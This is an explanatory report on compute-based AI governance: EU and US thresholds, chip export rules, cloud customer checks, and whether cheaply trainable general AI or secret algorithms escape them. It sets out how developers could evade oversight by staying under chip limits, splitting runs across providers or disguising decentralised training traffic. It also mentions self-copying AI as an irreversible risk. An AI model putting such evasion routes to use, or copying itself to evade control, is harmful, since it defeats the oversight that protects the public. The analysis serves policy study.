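# Governing general AI that can be trained with modest compute

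## What do today's controls on AI depend on?

Compute governance is the control of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computers that produce and run it. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are trained in data centres holding many thousands of specialised chips, which a handful of companies make and few organisations can afford. Governments can count these chips, restrict their sale and ask who is renting them, and most proposals for controlling advanced AI start with such measures. These proposals depend on the assumption that general AI, meaning a system that can learn and do the full range of human intellectual work, will need a lot of hardware. If a better learning method let small groups train such a system on machines they already own, most of these controls would fail to detect it.

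### Training, weights and inference

The models behind today's chatbots start as large networks of more or less random numbers. During training, computers run data through the network and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the outputs. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Producing them can cost many millions of dollars, but the weights are just a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without training it again. Running a trained model, as when a chatbot replies to a user's request, is called inference.

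Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to produce a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip often used as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 317 years, or ten thousand H100s about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom run at full speed.

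A single inference request uses far less compute than training. For a popular model, though, the compute used for all requests can eventually exceed the compute used for training by several orders of magnitude.

### Why compute became the point of control

A law can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or model weights, because chips are physical objects and the other three are information, which copies easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes four properties that help. Large training runs are detectable because they need big clusters that draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep a buyer from getting them. Computing power is easy to measure and report. The supply chain is also narrow, because a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the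 finest circuits.

Compute also appeals to legislators because a developer planning a large run knows roughly how many operations it will take, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the recitals of the European Union's AI Act rely on this, since they assume providers will know before training ends that they will cross the legal threshold. Training compute also tracks capability, at least loosely, and a high enough threshold exempts universities and small companies. The thresholds article makes all these points but still recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, because compute is a poor measure of how harmful a particular model is.

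Only the party that owns the machines can easily measure compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them rely on figures reported by developers themselves. None has an independent technical way to check that these figures are right or that a developer has disclosed every run.

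### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. The EU has two. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines normally count a model as general-purpose if it generates text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Providers of such models have documentation and transparency duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The compute count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

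Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026); the EU's postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk systems and leave the duties on models in place. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

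The 10^25 FLOP threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A provider above it may argue that its model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Under the Act's text, in *Article 51 classification of general purpose AI models*, the Commission must amend the thresholds when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary. So the drafters foresaw training that needs less compute, and European law could in principle reach a dangerous model trained with very little. But someone would first have to notice the model, which the FLOP threshold was meant to make possible.

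In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above the same threshold. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, with the heavier duties applying only to developers with large revenues.

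The policy writer Dean Ball, an early critic of compute thresholds, compared them in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) with US banking rules that tighten as a bank grows. Banks generally want to grow and will do so despite the rules. AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. In Ball's view, this leaves the regulator with two bad options. It can keep raising the threshold, so that it covers only the biggest firms while smaller ones reach the same capability below it, or it can leave the threshold unchanged and end up supervising much of the industry.

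### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has widened the restrictions several times. They also cover chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. For years, however, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them in a data centre in another country.

The newest rule goes after the hole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the US Commerce Department's export-control agency put into effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,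 Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI of every kind.)

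Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing power at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100 chips. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold, so the American export rule covers projects of broadly the same size. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The interim final rule is already binding, and the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

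The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that was never enforced. The rescission also removes an export classification for model weights, which was an attempt to control trained models as well as the hardware used to train them.

### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules, an idea from banking, require cloud providers to establish who rents their computers and sometimes why. Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and for reports on very large clusters, defined as those that exceed 10^20 operations per second and have fast networking between machines. Both measures lost that legal basis when the order was revoked in January 2025.

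Part of the idea has returned in the export rules. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters are expected to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. But the rule's purpose is narrow. The remote-access licence depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how many chips it uses, so it doesn't cover a European start-up or a Chinese laboratory renting two hundred H100s. Ansari adds that any such scheme would share a weakness, because a customer can split its work among several providers, each of which sees only a fragment.

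### The premise: general AI from a gaming computer

All three kinds of control depend on a project using many specialised chips. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argued that the most dangerous AI may not need large numbers of such chips. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI with learning algorithms similar in kind to those of the human brain. He expects it to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years.

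Byrnes argues from the human brain that a compact and very capable learning algorithm exists, and that someone will eventually work it out. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar layered structure, and Byrnes takes it to be a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Evolution changed little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and ourselves, yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which it evolved to do. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the cortex works, and whether it runs one uniform algorithm is contestable. The weaker claim that some physical system learns this well with a brain's resources is hard to dispute.

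Byrnes then makes three guesses.

- **Training compute.** One consumer gaming graphics card might suffice to train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022.
- **Number of actors.** Once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could use it, where governance proposals tend to imagine about five giant firms.
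- **Research effort.** Perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate the first version that does anything impressive from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in essentially every domain. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that today's methods keep improving, puts millions of person-years into the same gap.

The last guess is based on a difference from language models, which become useful quickly by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding by itself, and Byrnes expects that to be the hard part. Any obstacle that could keep it from reaching superintelligence would probably have stopped it earlier, before anyone found it impressive. Going from impressive to superintelligent might take two years at most, and possibly no time at all.

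If the first guess is right, today's thresholds would be useless. A card running at 10^14 FLOP per second for a year performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, which is roughly 1/3,000 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/30 of its threshold for a general-purpose model.

Byrnes does not defend this guess in the 2025 essay and refers readers to an earlier one, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which is mostly about running a general AI. The earlier essay starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, which estimates that the brain performs roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Byrnes judges 10^14 to be more than enough. At that rate, twenty years of learning would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below every threshold in force, but at the top of Carlsmith's range it would take about 6 × 10^25, above the European threshold. Byrnes also points out an unexplained discrepancy.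 The ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times smaller when extrapolated from brains than when extrapolated from language models. Byrnes presents these conclusions as hunches.

The main reason for doubt is that nobody has this algorithm, while the expensive method keeps working. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that large language models would never scale to superintelligence, and used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to show that a problem can resist everyone for decades and still have an elegant answer. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of mathematics' million-dollar prize questions, which about 10,000 of its AI agents found in 88 hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November that public models succeed half the time on tasks that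 take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Byrnes believed that language models had a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, so this progress makes the prediction look worse than it did in 2025, but it doesn't refute it. Byrnes's example of what language models cannot do was to found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help, and no AI is known to have done that. When the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees on any task.

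Even if Byrnes is wrong about language models, an efficient algorithm could still be discovered. Byrnes thinks language models are unlikely to discover it themselves, and argues that the world would face the same problem if they did. Mathematical work in 2026 makes such a discovery by language models more plausible than it was when Byrnes judged it unlikely.

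## How cheap must training become before those controls fail?

If training needed less compute, today's controls would fail at different points. Legal thresholds depend on the number of operations in a training run, export rules on the number of chips, and know-your-customer rules on the developer renting its computers instead of owning them. Rough arithmetic gives a failure point for each control, and shows that the compute needed for training would have to fall by a factor of about ten thousand between the first failure and the last, when a gaming computer would be enough.

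### The tightest limits proposed so far

The thresholds for the most capable models now start at 10^25 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval. The upper limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

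A limit on operations achieves little if people can reach it on unmonitored machines. The draft therefore also requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared, monitored facility. Few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. The threshold is also close to the lowest that inspectors could enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

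### How long training would take

The table gives training times for three sets of hardware, based on assumed peak speeds at 16-bit precision of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 and 160 trillion for a high-end gaming card. The calculations use 40% of these peaks as an estimate of actual speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The 750 rented chips fall just under the limit in the November 2026 export rule.

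| Training compute (FLOP) | 750 rented H100s | 16 H100s | One gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 months | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 10^24 | 39 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 10^23 | 4 days | 6 months | 50 years |
| 10^22 | 9 hours | 18 days | 5 years |
| 10^21 | 1 hour | under 2 days | 6 months |

Better engineering would shorten these times. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. On 16 H100s they get 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. A determined group could wait two years, and they acknowledge that the cluster limit may have to drop to eight H100s. However, the table may understate the difficulty of training on a single card, because it leaves out memory. A card could be fast enough but have too little memory.

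### What a brain-like system might need

One way to estimate the compute needed for brain-like AGI is to count the operations a human brain performs while growing up. Byrnes discussed this estimate in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), and took it from a draft report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. At 10^15 operations per second, about the middle of Carlsmith's estimates, the total is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP over 20 years and roughly 10^24 over 30.

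Cotra thought this figure was too low and multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because today's neural networks need far more data than a person ever sees and partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. She gave the approach a weight of only 5%, noting that rich companies could already have afforded such a run and had not produced anything transformative. Byrnes replied that companies could not have run an algorithm that nobody had discovered, and that Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to computer operations already allows for the inefficiency of machines.

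Byrnes expects the true figure to be well below 10^24, because running an algorithm directly takes less computation than simulating the neurons that carry it out. For example, some circuits of neurons only produce a steady rhythm. Simulating thirty neurons and their connections takes a lot of arithmetic, but one line of code that computes a sine wave could produce the same rhythm. Training may also need less than thirty years of experience, since some 15-year-olds program better than most adults.

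These are good reasons to expect a saving in compute, but they don't establish its size, and the gaming card needs a very big one. A brain-lifetime run would take three to five years on 16 H100s and more than 300 years on the card. Even at Byrnes's preferred 10^14 operations per second, 20 years of learning would take the card about 30 years. To finish in six months, training could use at most 10^21 FLOP. Spread over 20 years of experience, that is about 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second, roughly a sixth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range. So the gaming-card scenario, unlike one with a rack of data-centre chips, requires a method that uses much less computing than the brain seems to, much less experience, or some of both.

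### The order in which controls fail

Legal thresholds fail first. They stop applying once dangerous training takes less than 10^25 FLOP, even if the run still occupies hundreds of chips in a large data centre. A run using as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime would be about a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would still exceed the EU's lower threshold, but a covert project would not file the required documents.

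The controls on rented computers would fail next. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s abroad without triggering the export rule and, in theory, complete a brain-lifetime run in four to five weeks. The learning process would have to run about 300 times faster than a human life, and communication between chips might prevent that. Byrnes thought a speed-up of about 80 times was feasible with 2019 hardware, and at that speed the run would take several months. A know-your-customer rule that covered rentals of any size would at least record the company's name, but the record would look much like that of any other business renting chips.

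Once developers can train general AI on a rack in an office, they no longer need a cloud provider, so know-your-customer rules for cloud providers don't apply. A group that owned 16 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in six months. Under MIRI's draft this would be illegal without approval, but the cluster would be just small enough that it would not have to be in a monitored facility. Governments could still regulate the chip trade. Sellers can record who buys 16 data-centre chips, and export licences can keep some buyers from getting them.

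Chip sales records stop being useful for finding dangerous projects when the compute needed for training falls to between 10^22 and 10^21 FLOP. Ten gaming cards could perform 10^22 FLOP in six months, and a single card could perform 10^21. A dangerous project would then need only the hardware people use to play games, and a government could find it by tracking chips only if it monitored private computers in general.

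### How fast the requirement is falling

Even without a brain-like algorithm, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. Published estimates of this algorithmic progress range from about 3× to 60× a year, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, collects these estimates.

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and only their pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, combines many tests into one scale of capability and estimates how much models improved over time beyond what added compute explains. Its main result is about 6× a year, with a range from 2× to 50×. It excludes models known to be distilled, meaning trained to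 imitate a larger model, because their own training compute understates the total compute used to produce them.

The highest estimate is for how quickly others catch up. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI took a series of scores on a general index of AI ability and tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach each one. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell by 16× a year at the median score and by about 60× a year in a weighted average. Scher included distilled models, which makes sense if the question is how soon a small group could reproduce what a large company has done. But the individual results range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, which a critic who commented on Scher's post took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the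 tests in mind. When Scher removed two models that the critic suspected of distorting the result, the average dropped to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability, counting all stages of training, falls by 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^21, which a single gaming card can supply, after about eight years at 3× a year, four years at 10×, or a little over two at 60×.

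There are good reasons not to extend these trends so far. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models, and a group that relies on such text needs someone else to have trained the stronger model first. Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. In experiments, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000, but this extrapolates across six orders of magnitude. If this is typical, part of the algorithmic progress researchers measure comes from using more compute, and small projects benefit less from it.

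Byrnes is more sceptical still. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total perhaps 10×, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and a correction to how developers balance model size against data. Byrnes checks this estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes's guess is that this 600-fold saving combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the machines and 8× from better data, but Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models. If the breakdown is right, steady progress in language models will take a long time to make training possible on a gaming card, and the danger Byrnes has in mind would have to come from something other than that progress.

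### Small budgets and scattered chips

Small developers might catch up without any breakthrough, simply because extra compute buys the leaders less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at the same level and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8×. They measure performance by loss, a model's error in predicting text, which falls with training compute C according to

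loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The error can never drop below 1.7, so the leader's error approaches that floor and the poorer developer's gradually follows. With these numbers, the gap is widest after about three years and then shrinks. Under an older scaling law, the gap is widest after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", during which regulators can concentrate on a few companies. They conclude that limits on total compute may not keep advanced capabilities rare.

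The conclusion is weaker for the AI of 2026 than for the models Gundlach and colleagues describe. The formula applies to systems that imitate a fixed body of human text, and the researchers say they are uncertain about systems that learn by reinforcement or from self-generated data. In competitive settings, a tiny difference in error can also decide who wins. The researchers' evidence on training uses model size as a rough substitute for compute. It is inconclusive and, if anything, suggests a constant or growing gap.

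A project that still needs a lot of compute could spread it across smaller clusters. Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, discussed this in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024). If a know-your-customer rule starts at a certain amount of compute, anyone who wants to avoid it knows how small to make the pieces. Sixty racks of 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month if coordinating them took no time. In practice it takes a lot, because the machines must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, and the distance between sites slows this down. Ball did not know whether training could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. But he expected progress because large companies, universities and start-ups all have reasons to want it, and export controls give Chinese developers another.

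MIRI's draft tries to deal with this by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and by limiting both the memory and the speed of unmonitored clusters. Someone would still have to notice that the chips were connected. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might disguise it.

### Gradual erosion and sudden jumps

If the compute needed to train general AI falls steadily, governments can lower their thresholds to match. The EU's AI Act obliges the Commission to do so. Under an emergency procedure in MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the training thresholds or the cluster limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also give warning, since inspectors could see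 whether models of a given size were getting more capable.

Choosing a new threshold is hard because the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on how it is used, as Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff pointed out in 2025. OpenAI probably made its o1 model by training an existing model, GPT-4o, in step-by-step reasoning, using less than 10% more compute. This raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. A regulator who lowers a threshold to account for better pre-training would still miss gains like these, and would also need to change which compute counts toward it.

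Lowering the cluster limit also works only for a while. If the compute needed for training falls 3× a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. After three years it would be less than one H100, and after a little more than four it would be equivalent to a gaming card. Scher and colleagues accept this. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their draft restricts research as well as hardware.

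A sudden jump in efficiency would leave no time for any of this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. After another such step, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about two to remain as strict. A new paradigm could be much more abrupt, and they concede that their agreement "would not be robust" to one, because alternatives to deep learning would probably use far less compute. The warning system would also miss a method developed entirely in runs below 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors would never see it, so the first sign of it could be the finished system. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence would follow soon afterwards, it might then be too late for new rules.

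The likelihood of such a jump is very uncertain. Going from 10^25 to 10^21 FLOP would require a 10,000-fold efficiency gain, more than a thousand times the estimated gain from the transformer. Researchers have found larger savings only by extrapolating to large training runs, and those savings are not a precedent for making small runs powerful. The brain is still the main reason to take the possibility seriously, and the middle estimate based on it suggests that a rack or a small rented cluster could be enough for training.

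### Which losses are permanent

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later decided they had to. Barnett, a co-author of MIRI's draft, assumes controls like those in the draft and lists fifteen ways they could become unworkable. These fall into four groups: governments lose track of hardware, training thresholds stop working, someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, or political obstacles arise.

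Barnett rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new paradigms, together with methods that make a model more capable by running it for longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that can keep itself running and copy itself to new machines

All five involve information that people can copy. Nobody can make researchers forget a published method. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and no known technique would let one government prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Losses involving physical things are easier to reverse. Barnett rates untracked chips, a more dispersed chip industry and advances in decentralised training as difficult to reverse, though very wide distribution of hardware might be permanent in practice. Four problems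 count as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest a problem for governing cheap training. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if training needed only, for example, a single consumer graphics card. Continued algorithmic progress would eventually make that possible, and nobody can undo such progress. There is no clear point of no return before then. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do once trained, so Barnett advises governments to act before they have clear evidence.

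Most of the recommended steps would preserve control over large amounts of hardware. Governments would find existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chipmaking concentrated and encourage small customers to rent instead of buy. These steps would give governments more time if training costs fall gradually, and could still catch a project that needs a rented cluster or a rack of data-centre chips. They would do nothing against a project that needs only one gaming card, leaving only the algorithm to control.

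## Can an efficient learning algorithm be kept secret?

A government that can't find the computers can still try to stop people from learning the method. The United States has several laws for this, most of them written with weapons in mind. On past evidence, secrecy can slow the spread of an algorithm after it is discovered, sometimes by years, but it does much less to stop someone else from discovering it independently.

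### The legal tools

Ordinary classification would not cover an algorithm that a private laboratory developed with its own money. US officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, commissioned it or controls it.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, except data the government has chosen to release. No official has to decide that a document is secret. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, without public money or access to secret files, has created Restricted Data, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passes it on intending to harm the United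 States or help another country can go to prison for life. The government can also ask a court to block publication. It did so in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others printed much the same material.

Congress would have to pass a new law to treat learning algorithms this way, and the law would have to define what it covers. Learning algorithms are harder to define than bomb physics, which is a fairly separate subject, because they overlap with statistics, neuroscience and everyday software. The algorithm that most needs to be kept secret may also not exist yet. A definition broad enough to cover it would make a lot of harmless work secret, and a narrow one could easily miss it.

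Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent rights and spend up to two years in prison. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time. But the Act only affects people who apply for a patent, so it doesn't cover a company that keeps its method as a trade secret or a researcher who posts it online instead.

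Export controls cover technical data as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". If a learning algorithm were on the control list, a company in San Francisco might need the same licence to explain it to a Chinese engineer in its own office as to email it to Beijing. The rules exempt permanent residents, published information, and most university research whose results the researchers are free to publish. The deemed export rule therefore binds a company that already wants to keep its algorithm secret, but largely stops applying once someone lawfully publishes the algorithm.

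Laboratories can also choose to keep their algorithms secret for commercial reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness (2024) that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their algorithmic advances, although almost everything had been public a couple of years earlier. Trade-secret law lets a company sue an employee or rival who takes a method, but it doesn't protect against a competitor who works out the same method independently. The company may also later decide to publish the method itself.

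### How the US lost control of cryptography

Cryptography is probably the closest precedent, since its secrets are also mathematical. For decades after the Second World War, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had little outside competition. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical system based on the same idea.

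The government's first attempts to contain this work went badly. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineering association IEEE that presenting such papers to an international audience could break arms-export rules. MIT temporarily stopped mailing out the RSA paper, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and to a group of Seattle inventors who had built a voice scrambler. Both orders became public and caused protests, and the government lifted them within months. In the early 1980s the NSA settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it their papers before publication and were free to ignore its suggestions.

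By the 1990s the argument was mostly about software. The United States still treated strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the decade companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which were short enough that an attacker could try every possible key. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without filing charges. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt the program by scanning its source code from printed books, which the export rules did not cover. Software companies complained about lost sales, some courts treated code as speech, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the controls.

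Companies with lawyers and foreign customers obeyed the export controls on encryption, so for years much of the commercial software sold abroad had weak encryption. The controls worked badly against academics and volunteers, who only had to copy a text. A small group training general AI on its own computer would be more like the volunteers.

Two discoveries that were kept secret give some idea of how long secrecy can help. At GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, James Ellis conceived of public-key encryption in 1970, and Clifford Cocks worked out essentially the RSA system in 1973. GCHQ revealed this only in 1997, but the MIT team had found the same system four years after Cocks. IBM's secret stayed valuable for longer. By 1974 its researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and they kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir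 published the technique in 1990. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in those years, whereas many well-funded groups are looking for better AI algorithms, so a secret in AI would probably stay valuable for less than sixteen years.

### The NSA's request in 2026

The NSA is again trying to slow cryptography research, this time at AI companies. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered work on code-breaking at the agency's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. They also said the NSA is considering rules that would require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and would give the agency a first look at significant findings.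 Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The companies and the government kept the matter secret for months, discussing it privately since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies have not broken the encryption, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused.

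On 2 December the government made part of this public. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the government's announcement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. The statement does not mention a pause. It cites Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, for the view that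 slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Goldwasser (2026) had made that argument the day before in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objecting to confusing the withholding of a dangerous result with the slowing of research. Goldwasser supports withholding a result while people repair the affected systems, but considers slowing the research itself a mistake, because outsiders find flaws by attacking systems openly, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, put the last point more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

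Only part of this reasoning applies to a learning algorithm. When researchers find a weakness in a cipher, engineers can switch to a different one, so more research makes everyone safer in the end. Post-quantum encryption, designed to resist quantum computers, is ready as a replacement, and the two companies plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027. Nobody has a comparable fix for a published method of building dangerous AI, so the case for openness is weaker for general AI. The doubt about containment still applies and is, if anything, greater, because far more people work on machine learning than on breaking ciphers.

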